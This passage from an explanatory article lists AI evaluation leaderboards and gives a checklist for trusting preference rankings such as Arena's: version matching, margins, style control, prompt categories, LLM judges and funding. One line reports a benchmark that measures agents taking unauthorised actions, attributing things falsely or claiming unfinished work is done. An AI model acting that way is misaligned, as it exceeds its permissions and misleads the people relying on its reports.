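- AutoEvals, from July, ranks models with reward models that Arena built from its users' preferences. These could inherit the voters' liking for length unless Arena corrects for it.
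- The Alignment Index, from October, measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work that they haven't.

### What to check before trusting a ranking

A reader who wants to choose a model from a preference ranking can check several things first:

- **Is it the same model?** The name should match the version on sale, including its reasoning setting. A preliminary score may change as people vote on the released version.
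- **Is the lead large enough to matter?** Models with overlapping rank spreads are effectively tied. Even a clear lead of 20 points means winning only about 53% of votes.
- **What happens without style control?** A model that ranks well both ways is a safer choice than one that drops ten places. If a model does drop, its answers may be attractive but no more useful, or they may be longer for a good reason. Reading a few of them is the only way to tell.
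- **Do the prompts resemble the intended use?** Arena has separate rankings for eight groups of occupations and for expert prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total. A lawyer should look at the legal ranking, although a smaller category has fewer votes and wider margins of error.
- **Who or what was the judge?** A win rate from an LLM judge depends on the judge, the reference answers and the prompt, as well as on any correction for length.
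- **Who pays for the leaderboard?** As Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports, Arena earns about $100 million a year from evaluations that it sells to AI companies and other businesses. Some of its customers therefore have a stake in the results. That doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but it makes public data and clear rules on private testing more important.

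For an important decision, the reader can then test the two or three best candidates on 20 of their own prompts. They can give each model the same instructions about length and format, hide the models' names, and check the facts in the responses before choosing. Twenty prompts are too few to separate models that are nearly equal, but they may reveal a habit that most voters enjoy but the reader dislikes.
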